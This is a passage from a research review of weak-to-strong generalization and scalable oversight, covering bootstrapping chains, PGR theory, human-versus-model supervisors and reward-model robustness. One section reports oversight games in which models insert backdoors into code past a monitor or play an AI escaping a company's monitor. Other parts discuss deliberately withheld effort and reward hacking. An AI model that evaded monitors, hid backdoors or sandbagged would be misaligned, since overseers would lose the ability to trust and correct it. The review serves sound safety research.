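2. This student then supervises the next one. If its shortfall is e, it performs e points below its own ceiling, which is itself d points below the next student's ceiling. The gap is therefore d + e.
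3. The next student's shortfall is (1 − p)(d + e).
4. The same rule applies at every later step.

With p = 0.4 and d = 10, the first shortfall is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the second is 0.6 × (10 + 6) = 9.6. The table compares the chain with a single jump over the same distance, also with a PGR of 0.4.

| Steps | Distance covered | Shortfall with a chain | Shortfall with a single jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
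| 2 | 20 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 11.8 | 18 |
| 5 | 50 | 13.8 | 30 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.9 | 60 |

The single jump leaves 6n points after n steps' worth of distance. The chain's shortfall settles at the value of e that one more step leaves unchanged. Solving e = (1 − p)(d + e) gives

e = (1 − p)d / p

which is 15 in this example. Each student inherits its supervisor's shortfall, but it also recovers 40 per cent of it. At 15 points, the amount recovered equals the amount that the new step adds.

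The limit on the shortfall depends heavily on p, and it can still be far too large when p is low. With steps of 10 points, the limit is 2.5 points at a PGR of 0.8 and 10 points at 0.5. At 0.1, the typical figure for OpenAI's reward modelling, the limit is 90 points, so the final student would perform like a well-taught model nine steps below it.

Smaller steps reduce the final shortfall but probably can't eliminate it, because each round of training is likely to introduce some errors of its own. The formula leaves out these errors, so it implies that halving the step size halves the final shortfall and that a long enough chain of tiny steps would leave almost none. If each round adds a further c points to the shortfall regardless of step size, the limit becomes ((1 − p)d + c) / p. With p = 0.4 and c = 1, steps of 10 points lead to a shortfall of 17.5 and steps of 1 point to a shortfall of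 4, and the limit stays above 2.5 however small the steps are.

### When the chain breaks down

The result depends on p not falling towards zero at higher levels. If p varies but never drops below some positive minimum, the shortfall stays below the limit for that minimum. If p falls towards zero, however slowly, the shortfall eventually exceeds any bound. For example, if p starts at 0.4 and halves at each step, the shortfalls are 6, 12.8, 20.5, 29.0 and 38.0. The shortfall after five steps is larger than the 30 that a single jump with a PGR of 0.4 would leave.

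There are reasons to expect p to fall. In ordinary weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor learns from correct labels, but a later supervisor in the chain learns from another model's labels. The errors that survived previous rounds may be unusually easy for the next student to learn. In the simplest theory of weak-to-strong learning, a student inherits every part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. If each student can represent everything its supervisor can, p is zero from then on, and the shortfall grows by the full step size each time. Harder tasks at higher levels could also lower p by making the right answers harder for the student to pick out.

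A direct test of the assumption would be to build a long chain of equal steps, with each student supervising the next, and measure PGR separately at each step. The assumption fails if PGR falls from step to step, or if the shortfall keeps growing by similar amounts when it should be levelling off. Better overall performance than a single jump wouldn't confirm the assumption, because a chain can keep that advantage for several steps while PGR at each step is already falling.

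Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a short chain on chess puzzles, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B. The first two rows below use plain training on weak labels.

| Method | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump from the 0.6B model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Single jump with filtered labels | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain with filtered labels | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
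| Training on correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With plain training, the chain helped only modestly. Its scores imply a PGR of 0.59 for the step from 4B to 8B and 0.84 from 8B to 14B, so there is no sign of p falling. But two steps are a weak test, particularly as the ceiling rose by less than 4 points between the 4B and 14B models. All the models scored zero before training, so some of what they learned may have been how to format their answers as required.

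The gain from the chain was larger with filtered labels. The filter is a "trust function", a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct. The student trains only on the labels the function rates highest. The final student scored 8.2 points higher than the model trained on correct labels. Much of that advantage comes from which puzzles the filter selects. In the single-jump experiment, a 14B model trained on the selected puzzles with the correct moves scored 43.6 per cent, almost the same as the 44.1 per cent for the student trained on the supervisor's moves. A model trained on correct moves for randomly selected puzzles scored only 39.9 per cent. The selected puzzles were easier on average, but training on randomly chosen puzzles of similar difficulty didn't reproduce the benefit for the larger students.

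Training the filter also requires correct labels. For chess, the researchers trained trust functions on solved puzzles from the same collection. People supervising a chain of superhuman models would run out of solved problems at some level, and would have to hope that a filter trained on easier ones still worked. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that trust functions usually transferred to another dataset with the same answer format, such as from one multiple-choice set to another, but worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

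### What theory predicts for much stronger students

Experiments cover a limited range of models, so any claim about far larger gaps is an extrapolation. In mathematical models of weak-to-strong learning, researchers can take the student's size to infinity.

Oliveira and Paquette did this for two-layer networks in which only the last layer learns. They measured error on a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. They found that even an infinitely wide student's error can't fall below the square of its supervisor's error, whatever the task and whenever training stops. If the supervisor's error is 0.2, the student's is at least 0.04. The ceiling model's error is 0 in this limit, so PGR can't exceed 1 minus the supervisor's error, or 0.8 in the example.

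A fixed supervisor therefore sets a floor on the student's error that greater student capability doesn't remove. Again, whether the shortfall grows depends on the scale. Measured as error, it stays constant once the student reaches the floor, but on a scale where each tenfold reduction in error counts as one step, the ceiling keeps rising as students grow, so the shortfall grows without limit.

The student often can't reach the floor either, because reaching it depends on stopping training at the right time. If a task has simple and complicated parts, there may be no single stopping time that is right for both.

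#### Better scaling laws

Another approach is to ask how fast errors shrink. A scaling law describes error as a power of some resource, such as the number of training examples n. If error is proportional to n^(−0.5), a hundredfold increase in n cuts it to a tenth. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a student can have a steeper scaling law than its supervisor, where n is the number of correctly labelled examples the supervisor learned from.

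PGR would rise with the number of examples, n, if the student's error fell faster than the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor's error is n^(−0.25), the student's is n^(−0.5) and the ceiling model's is negligible. With 100 examples the errors are 0.32 and 0.10, for a PGR of 0.68. With 10,000 examples they are 0.10 and 0.01, for a PGR of 0.90. If both laws had the same exponent, the student's error would stay a constant fraction of the supervisor's and PGR would not change.

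The answer depends on how well the supervisor was trained:

- If the supervisor's size and its penalty on large weights are chosen optimally, no student can have a steeper law.
- If the supervisor is badly tuned and mostly suffers from having fitted noise in its training labels, a suitable student can always improve on its law. It can even achieve the best possible rate when the supervisor's own error doesn't shrink with more data.
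- If the supervisor's errors come mainly from being too simple or too heavily restricted, a steeper law is possible only in some cases, and only for a student wider than its supervisor.

In the second case, the student's advantage comes from correcting bad tuning and may not involve greater capability. When the supervisor provides unlimited labels, the student even has to be narrower than its supervisor to get the steeper law. This kind of improvement provides little evidence about whether weak supervision can bring out the abilities of a much stronger model.

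The theory also describes supervisors that keep improving as they receive more correct labels. A human supervising increasingly capable models is closer to the case Oliveira and Paquette analyze, where the supervisor's error is fixed. Both analyses concern networks that learn only their last layer, so neither can predict the exponent for a language model.

#### More labels may not help

If larger students fall further short, more weak labels may not make up the difference. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), plain training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer as the number of labels grows. Both the labels and the strong model's own behavior are biased, and mixing the two generally doesn't cancel the biases. In the same paper, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

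Extra labels can also remove an earlier gain, as they did in the linear models of Zeinalpour and Najafi and the language models of *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The latter study trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens (word fragments). It also fitted a formula in which the student's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, equals the teacher's loss plus a positive amount that shrinks towards zero as the student and its dataset grow. Taken literally, the formula predicts that a very large student with unlimited data ends up exactly as good as its teacher, which is a PGR of 0.

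The formula is incomplete because it never allows a student to beat its teacher, and some students in the same experiments did. The students also began with random weights, so they had no earlier knowledge for the teacher's labels to bring out. A pretrained student might keep some of its advantage for longer. A trend measured with tens of thousands of labels may not continue if developers use many more labels for larger students. Researchers who compare student sizes should report how the number of labels changed with size.

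### Oversight as a game between unequal players

PGR assumes that the student isn't trying to mislead anyone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the opposite case. They model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour or find the truth, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get past it. No one trains on anyone's labels. The researchers instructed existing language models to play both roles in four games:

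- **Debate:** The two debaters are Houdinis, and the judge is the Guard.
- **Mafia:** One Houdini hides among five villagers, who are the Guards and try to vote it out.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini inserts a hidden flaw into a program that still passes its original tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** The Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

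#### From win rates to a 400-point gap

Each model gets two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, chosen to fit the win rates between all pairs. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings mean a 50 per cent chance. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time.

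The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off when further ability no longer helps. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the oversight games, the slopes of the lines indicate whether Guards or Houdinis benefit more from greater general ability.

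| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. Engels and colleagues allow for a chain, as in bootstrapping, where each model that a Guard successfully oversees becomes the next Guard. They assume that every step must succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success and report the result for the number of steps that makes success most likely.

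Dividing the capability gap into more steps makes each game easier for the Guard, but it has to win every game. Suppose both roles benefit equally from general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, it has an even chance of winning. With two steps of 200 points, it has a 76 per cent chance of winning each game and a 58 per cent chance of winning both. With three equal steps, the chance of winning them all falls to 56 per cent. If the Guard has no advantage over a Houdini of the same ability, a single step is best, with a 9 per cent chance of success, and two steps reduce that to 6 per cent.

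The Debate figure is much higher than the others but barely above chance, because a judge that guesses is right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two of them were 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue without leveling off.

The Backdoor Code slope is less worrying than it might seem, because most of the benefit of greater ability came from programming skill, with no sign of better deception. More capable Houdinis were better at producing a working backdoor, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and in Wargames the models only described how they would escape. Such results are better evidence about how oversight could scale than about the actual chance of losing control of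 an AI system.

#### What the game measures that PGR doesn't

Unlike the student in a PGR experiment, which has no reason to hide anything, a Houdini works against its overseer. A student with a PGR near 1 on test questions could still defeat its supervisor if it had a motive to. The game also has a separate slope for each side, so it shows whether oversight weakens because overseers improve too slowly or because the systems they oversee improve too fast. Its result is a probability of failure, which someone deciding whether to deploy a model can compare with the risk they will accept.

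The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chain. With a constant PGR, each student recovers part of the shortfall it inherits, and the total shortfall levels off. With a constant chance of winning each game, the risk of a loss grows with every step. A Guard that wins 90 per cent of the time at each step has only a 35 per cent chance of winning all of the first ten. The first calculation suits honest mistakes, which a later student can partly correct, while the second suits deception, because a deceptive model that passes inspection becomes the trusted overseer of the next one.

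Unlike PGR, the game doesn't measure how much ability flawed labels bring out in training. Engels and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat training on weak labels as another game, with its own ratings and best number of steps, but they didn't try it.

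## Whether results with weak models carry over to human supervisors

Trends in PGR are informative about human oversight only if human supervisors would get results similar to those of the small models that stand in for them. Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic. Future models may imitate people more easily than today's models imitate small models, and the test tasks may already have appeared in the pretraining data of today's models.

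### Predicting people and predicting small models

Language models are pretrained on text that people wrote, so they learn what people tend to say, including what people get wrong. They don't learn from pretraining to predict the mistakes of a particular smaller model. A superhuman student trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, and perform only at human level.

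In one of the most encouraging results so far, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones when there is little fine-tuning data. Earlier research on distillation, which trains one network on another's predictions, also found that networks struggled to match those predictions even when they had the capacity to. If larger models get better at predicting people but not at predicting small models, larger students could copy more of their supervisors' errors once people supply the labels.

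This is expected but has not been measured yet. An optimist can also reply that being able to predict what people would say isn't enough to make the student copy them. The human answer would also have to be easier to learn than the right one, and a more capable model probably represents both more clearly.

There is some evidence that human opinions can make it harder to elicit the truth from a model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that try to draw out a pretrained model's knowledge without labels for the task. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers added a line to the prompt in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points.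 Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the character's opinion had more effect because it is more salient to the model.

In another test, the model had to judge whether political claims were factually correct. With all but one group of methods, its answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy.

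Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training. Labels that are mostly right would push a student towards the truth, which the methods they studied did not do. But human labels could also make the problem worse. The character's opinion in the maths test was unrelated to the right answer, whereas a model's prediction of what people think will closely match human labels, including the wrong ones. The confidence loss may not help either. Canavan and colleagues note that it resembles the techniques they studied, and it reinforces whatever the student already predicts firmly, which could be what people believe.

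OpenAI's experiment on ChatGPT preference data is a poor guide to this problem, although its subject is the closest to real practice. The experiment used human raters' choices as the ground truth, so a student could raise its PGR by predicting what people would choose, including their mistakes. If people were the supervisors, the same skill would help the student copy its supervisors. Even with that advantage, PGR on this data was only about 10 per cent.

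### Abilities already visible in the training text

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining data included questions similar to those in SciQ, a set of science questions. Superhuman abilities can't appear in pretraining data in the same way, because people have never demonstrated them. A model would have to learn them indirectly, for example through reinforcement learning, and they might be harder to elicit.

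Much of the support for this objection comes from the prompting results. If five examples in a prompt can improve the largest models about as much as fine-tuning does, the supervisor only has to indicate the task. A high PGR would then be little evidence that weak supervision can elicit knowledge that is harder to reach.

One reply is that the supervisor's mistakes still mattered, since prompts with weak labels gave worse results than prompts with correct ones. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss also generally beat both plain fine-tuning and prompting with weak labels. Burns and colleagues conjecture that exposure in pretraining helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when the model would expect to see such a task in ordinary text. If so, this exposure helped the fine-tuned students less than the prompting results suggest. They left the conjecture for later work.

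Chess is an intermediate case. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, but it recorded the moves they played, and the puzzles ask for the best move. The right answers were therefore probably less familiar to the models than those to simple science questions, and PGR on chess fell as the student models got larger. If the leakage objection is right, PGRs should be lower on chess, but chess also differs from the science questions in other ways, such as requiring the model to write out a move instead of answering yes or no.

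The image experiment answers the objection better. Its students saw no category labels in pretraining, yet they recovered roughly half of the gap under AlexNet's supervision. Burns and colleagues conclude that the experiment is free of pretraining leakage. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, objects to treating "unlabeled" as a synonym for "without human supervision", because people also influence such models through the choice of data and training objective. That influence is much weaker than providing the labels. A larger limitation is that the students sorted photographs into categories that people invented and can usually recognise. The experiment therefore shows that weak labels can elicit knowledge the model never saw in labelled form, but it doesn't show that they can elicit superhuman knowledge.

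*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines how the effect develops during pretraining, using hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students outperformed their supervisors only when they were based on later checkpoints. They were also more likely to succeed the more their model represented concepts as simple directions in its internal activity.

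Weak-to-strong generalization in language models therefore depends heavily on what pretraining provides. But longer pretraining gives a model both better general concepts and more text resembling the test questions, so these results fit the leakage objection as well as the optimistic view. Researchers could separate the two by removing text related to a task from the pretraining data and measuring how much PGR falls.

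### Human mistakes and small-model mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students, so it matters whether people and small models make the same kinds of mistakes. They probably share some, because some mistakes come from ambiguity in the task, which is likely to mislead people too. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates labelling errors caused by this ambiguity from those caused by a model's limitations. A more advanced model made fewer errors due to its limitations, but the errors due to ambiguity changed by less than 1 per cent on each of four tasks.

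Students can sometimes outperform human teachers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of human chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They trace this to low-temperature sampling, which makes a model choose its most probable moves more often. If players make different mistakes, the most probable move can be better than the one any single player would choose. But the same method would reproduce mistakes that most players make. How well it would work for human oversight depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same ones when they judge work beyond their understanding.

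#### Training on labels from people

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared labels from people with labels that a pretrained model produced for itself. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works as follows:

1. Give a few examples random labels (typically eight).
2. Pick another example and have the model predict its label from the examples labelled so far.
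3. Correct any logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both being labelled correct.
4. Keep the new label if it makes the whole set more consistent and its labels easier to predict from one another. Occasionally keep one that doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier labels when necessary.

On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.5 per cent after training on human labels and 68.0 per cent after training on ICM's labels. Each human training label came from one person, while the test answers were the majority view of four people. The model therefore performed slightly worse after training on human labels than it was capable of performing.

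The gap was much larger on a task where models far outperform people. The task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Five human annotators were right 60 per cent of the time on the test questions. The model reached about 80 per cent with either correct labels or ICM's labels, but Wen and colleagues found that prompting it with human labels did not bring out its full ability.

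This is a rare case of people supervising a model that is better than they are, but it doesn't show that the model imitated human errors. The model may instead have had too little information about the task. There were only 48 training examples, and people labelled 53.8 per cent of them correctly, barely better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also found that models did better when prompted with ICM's labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, random errors did less harm than a weak model's errors. The results may differ because ICM's labels come from the student itself. Wen and colleagues suspect that labels work better when they fit the model's own understanding of the task, even where they are wrong. Human labels might fit that understanding better or worse than a small model's labels do.

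Ignoring human labels altogether doesn't work for every task, because labels contain information about what people want that a model can't always infer on its own. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, since nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that preference.

#### Labelling only what people understand

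People can also avoid many of their own mistakes by labelling only easy examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that, in several settings, models trained on easy examples did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard examples. On OpenAI's language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well too, though adding harder examples generally improved accuracy. Training on easy chess puzzles did not help models solve the hardest ones.

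Canavan and colleagues tested an especially large jump between tasks. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its ROC AUC was 0.87 with a 70B Llama model but only 0.67 with an 8B model (0.5 is chance). Training on easy tasks can therefore transfer surprisingly far, but not reliably.

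The comparison between human and small-model supervisors needs a more direct test. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models. Adults would know the right answers, so researchers could compute PGR as usual, and the student model would learn from human mistakes. The experiment would also test whether student models imitate people more easily than they imitate small models.

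### Accuracy and intent

PGR measures whether a student gives the right answers, not what its goals are. A model can be good at recognising unsafe code and still write it when given a different task. Burns and colleagues want to elicit abilities such as judging whether an action is dangerous or whether a statement is true, and then use the student as a reward model for training another system or as an oracle that people consult. In either case, someone has to check separately how the resulting system behaves.

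*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* distinguishes honesty, which means reporting what a model believes, from truthfulness, which means reporting what is true. Even for questions about facts, comparing answers with ground truth tests only truthfulness. A student that falls 10 points short of its ceiling may have failed to work out some answers, or it may have worked them out and instead reported what its supervisor would have said. PGR is the same in both cases, although only the second is a failure of honesty.

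Since the experiments assume that pretrained models are not deceptive, a model that deliberately withheld effort would undermine the measurement.

Burns and colleagues also assume that people don't have to settle hard philosophical questions about human values before aligning a superhuman researcher. That researcher might have to answer such questions itself to align its successors. Nobody could compute a PGR for those questions, because nobody would have the correct answers.

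### Training another model against the student

A reward model's accuracy measures how well the model scores typical replies. Training an assistant against the model pushes the assistant towards the replies the model scores highest, which it may overrate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes reward hacking as optimising an imperfect reward and getting high-scoring but low-quality results.

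Best-of-N sampling is a simple example of this search. A model writes N replies, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a flaw that makes the reward model give it the top score. In a test on random pairs of replies, the flaw affects only about 0.2 per cent of pairs, so it hardly changes accuracy or PGR. But with 100 replies, the reward model picks a flawed one about 10 per cent of the time, and with 1,000 replies about 63 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also warns that a larger N can make reward hacking worse when the reward model is flawed.

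Researchers can measure how far an assistant has learned to exploit a reward model's quirks by scoring the same replies with a second reward model that played no part in the training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two scores shows the extent of the exploitation. *From Curiosity to Caution* discusses a 2023 experiment in which using several reward models together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

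Burns and colleagues said that an important next test was to run reinforcement learning against a student with a high PGR. Their alignment plan depends on either the elicited concepts withstanding optimisation or only a little optimisation being needed. Several later experiments are relevant to this.

Wen and colleagues carried out the largest of them. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet against it for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant against a reward model that had learned from high-quality human labels. On average the two assistants scored about the same, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

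The assistants scored about the same even though the human-supervised reward model was more accurate on average on RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy was therefore an imperfect guide to how well a reward model worked in training. The result is encouraging for rewards that don't depend on human labels, but the scores came from a third reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, which could have missed flaws it shared with the reward models used in training. The experiment also had no weak supervisor, so it doesn't show whether a high PGR predicts robustness.

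In *Weak Reward Model Transforms Generative Models into Robust Causal Event Extraction Systems* (2024), the reward model learned partly from weak labels. One classifier learned from a small part of the data and then labelled the rest. A second classifier of the same type, used as the reward model, learned from the original labels and the first classifier's more confident ones. A model trained against this second classifier performed competitively with one trained against a fully supervised classifier. The task was narrow, however, and the student classifier was no stronger than the one supervising it.

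*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tests reward models trained only on easy problems with correct labels. The best model trained against them with reinforcement learning scored 34.0, compared with 33.0 for the previous best model, which had trained on problems of all difficulties. This shows that a reward model can remain useful on problems harder than those people supervised it on, but not that it can overcome wrong labels.

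Tests on unfamiliar data are less encouraging. Optimising an assistant against a reward model can lead it to write replies unlike those the reward model learned from, so it is risky to use a reward model that transfers poorly. Le and colleagues trained a Qwen student on one dataset of helpfulness preferences, using their penalty on changes to its internal representations. The student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on that dataset and by 4.69 on a second. On a third it did 2.61 points worse than its supervisor, even though all three datasets were about helpfulness and no one was searching for the student's weaknesses.

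A more complete test would train assistants against several weakly supervised reward models with different PGRs and judge the assistants against correct answers. If the reward models with higher PGRs also stayed more accurate as training continued, PGR would be a useful sign of robustness.

### Whether today's ratios are too high or too low

Easy imitation and pretraining leakage would both make today's PGRs overestimate the PGR under human supervision, by an unknown amount. In the worst case, where imitating people is as easy as reading the supervisor's answer in the prompt, this overestimate would account for nearly all of the measured PGR.

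Tidy test data probably inflates PGR further. OpenAI's language tasks had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and Burns and colleagues got poor results from confidence losses when the data was highly unbalanced. Many safety tasks are unbalanced, because most of the code or behaviour that people review is harmless. Canavan and colleagues add that standard datasets often contain nothing more salient to the model than the truth, while real tasks may.

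Differences between human and small-model errors could bias the results in either direction. PGR would be lower with human supervisors if their mistakes were widely shared and easy to predict, and higher if the mistakes varied from person to person and partly cancelled out.

Because of the problems with intent and optimisation, even a PGR of 1 would not be enough to show that a model is safe to deploy or to use as a reward. These problems don't make PGR wrong as a measure of accuracy.

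Today's experiments could also understate what human supervisors can achieve. A GPT-2-level supervisor labels every example it receives, including those it can't label reliably. People can leave out examples they don't understand or ask another model for a critique. They can also train a model to follow instructions on tasks they can check, then give it instructions for harder ones. If raters were close to guessing, a sensible developer would try these alternatives before training on their labels. PGR from plain training on poor labels may therefore understate how well human oversight as a whole can work, even if it overstates how well that particular method would work.

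## Estimating the ratio when nobody knows the right answers

Calculating PGR requires correct answers both to train the ceiling model and to score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on a test set. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that nobody will have these answers for superhuman tasks that people can't evaluate. Sandwiching experiments avoid this problem by using tasks that experts can judge, so they can't measure PGR on tasks beyond the experts' ability either.

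Without correct answers, researchers can still measure how often the student and the supervisor agree. On yes-or-no questions, the gap between their scores can't exceed the percentage of questions on which they disagree. If they agree on 98 per cent of questions, the student is at most 2 points better or worse than its supervisor, which rules out a large gain. If they agree on 80 per cent, the student could be anywhere from 20 points worse to 20 points better, so low agreement doesn't establish a large gain.

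To learn more, researchers can look inside the models, pay for a small number of correct labels, or extrapolate from easier problems.

### Predicting performance from model internals

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) derives a measure that predicts how well a student will do under different supervisors, using only unlabelled inputs and the models' internal activity. The theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to a fixed representation, which is the list of numbers a pretrained model computes for each input. The principal part of this representation is the part whose patterns look the same in a training sample as in the whole population of inputs. The theory assumes that the rest is either small or too uniform to distinguish one input from another, so only what a model learns through the principal part affects its answers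 to new questions.

The argument then has three steps:

1. The supervisor makes mistakes where the correct answers follow patterns that its principal representation can't express.
2. As in the simplest theory of weak-to-strong learning, the student learns only the mistakes that it can express itself, here through its own principal representation.
3. The harm done by weak supervision therefore depends on the overlap between what the supervisor can't express and what the student can.

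As a formula, with y as the list of n correct labels,

prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here I − P_w removes from y everything the supervisor can express, and P_s keeps the part of the remainder that the student can express. The prediction gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's, so it stands in for the shortfall.

The formula still contains the correct labels. Xue and colleagues remove them by using the largest prediction gap that any set of labels of the same overall size could produce. The result depends only on the two models and the inputs, but it is an upper limit on the gap rather than an estimate of it.

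One of their examples shows how loose this limit can be. The correct answer is a number with a variance of 1, and the supervisor's input is that number mixed with noise. The supervisor's best prediction has a squared error of 0.4. The student's representation contains the correct answer without noise, so the student drops the noise in the weak labels. But it also learns to shrink its predictions as the supervisor does, to 0.6 times the correct answer, for an error of 0.16. The ceiling model's error is close to 0, so PGR is 0.6. The worst-case limit on the student's error is 0.4, which is no better than the supervisor's error. A tighter version of the limit gives exactly 0.16 here, but it includes the ceiling model's error, which someone without correct labels would have to assume.

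The measure did better in experiments than this example might suggest. In each experiment, Xue and colleagues trained the same student under many different supervisors and checked whether the measure ranked the resulting students correctly. They used 150 small transformers to supervise a chemistry model, 22 text-embedding models to supervise a stronger one on questions about ethics, and 28 small language models to supervise Qwen-7B on science questions, product reviews and everyday stories. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. It also worked among the smaller language models, where the supervisor's size was a poor predictor of the student's error.

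Several things limit the measure's use for human oversight. It ranks supervisors for one student but doesn't give a value for PGR. Because the student never changed within an experiment, the results don't show whether the measure can predict what happens as students become more capable. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers also tried up to 98 combinations of settings per dataset and reported the best, which they could identify only by knowing the students' true errors. This may not matter much, since even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6. The most basic limit is that the measure needs the supervisor's internal representation, which nobody can read from a person.

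### The same observations with opposite gains

Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data can't in general reveal whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Their example uses three independent quantities, u, z and v, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student has the features u and z but not v, so after training on the supervisor's labels it predicts 2u + z.

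Now suppose the correct answer is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The inputs, the supervisor's predictions and the student's predictions are the same in both cases, but the errors differ. If the correct answer is ½u + v, the supervisor is off by 1.5u + z, for an average squared error of 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The other errors can be calculated the same way.

| | Correct answer is ½u + v | Correct answer is −½u − v |
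|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Ceiling model's squared error | 1 | 1 |
| Gain over the supervisor | −1 | 3 |
| PGR | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The student differs from its supervisor only in leaving out v. This removes something the supervisor got right if the correct answer contains v, and removes a mistake if it contains −v. A method that uses no correct labels cannot distinguish these cases, so in one of them it must be wrong at least half the time about whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs and any number of trained students.

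The misfit between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues relate to the student's gain, is 1 in both cases. Their theorem doesn't apply because the student can't represent the correct answer. When it can, the gain equals the misfit in this kind of linear model, and no labels are necessary. Li and Cai's analysis also covers the cases in between. For a student that finds the closest fit to its labels, it implies that the gain lies in the range

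misfit ± 2 × √(misfit × ceiling model's error)

In the example this is 1 ± 2, so the two cases are at the ends of the range. If the ceiling model's error were only 0.09, the range would be 0.4 to 1.6 and the student would certainly have improved. In general, the student must have improved if the ceiling model's error is less than a quarter of the misfit. Xue and colleagues consider it plausible that a superhuman model would be almost perfect if people could give it correct labels. Someone who believes this could conclude a good deal from misfit alone, but couldn't test that belief without correct labels.

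Li and Cai's result is consistent with the success of Xue and colleagues' measure, which assumes that the supervisor learned from correct labels by a known procedure. Knowing this rules out many possible sets of right answers. Li and Cai prove that it sometimes, but not always, rules out all but the true one, even when the supervisor followed the procedure exactly. Nobody has an equation for how a human supervisor arrives at an answer.

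### What a few correct labels can settle

The missing information in the example is a single number. Since the supervisor's and student's predictions are known, the gain reduces to

gain = 1 − 2 × average of (correct answer × v)

One accurate label is enough for someone who already knows that the truth is one of the two candidates, because on an input where u and v are both +1, the correct answer is either 1.5 or −1.5. Someone who doesn't know the candidates can estimate the average from a random sample. With 25 accurate labels, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.2, which is easily small enough to tell −1 from 3.

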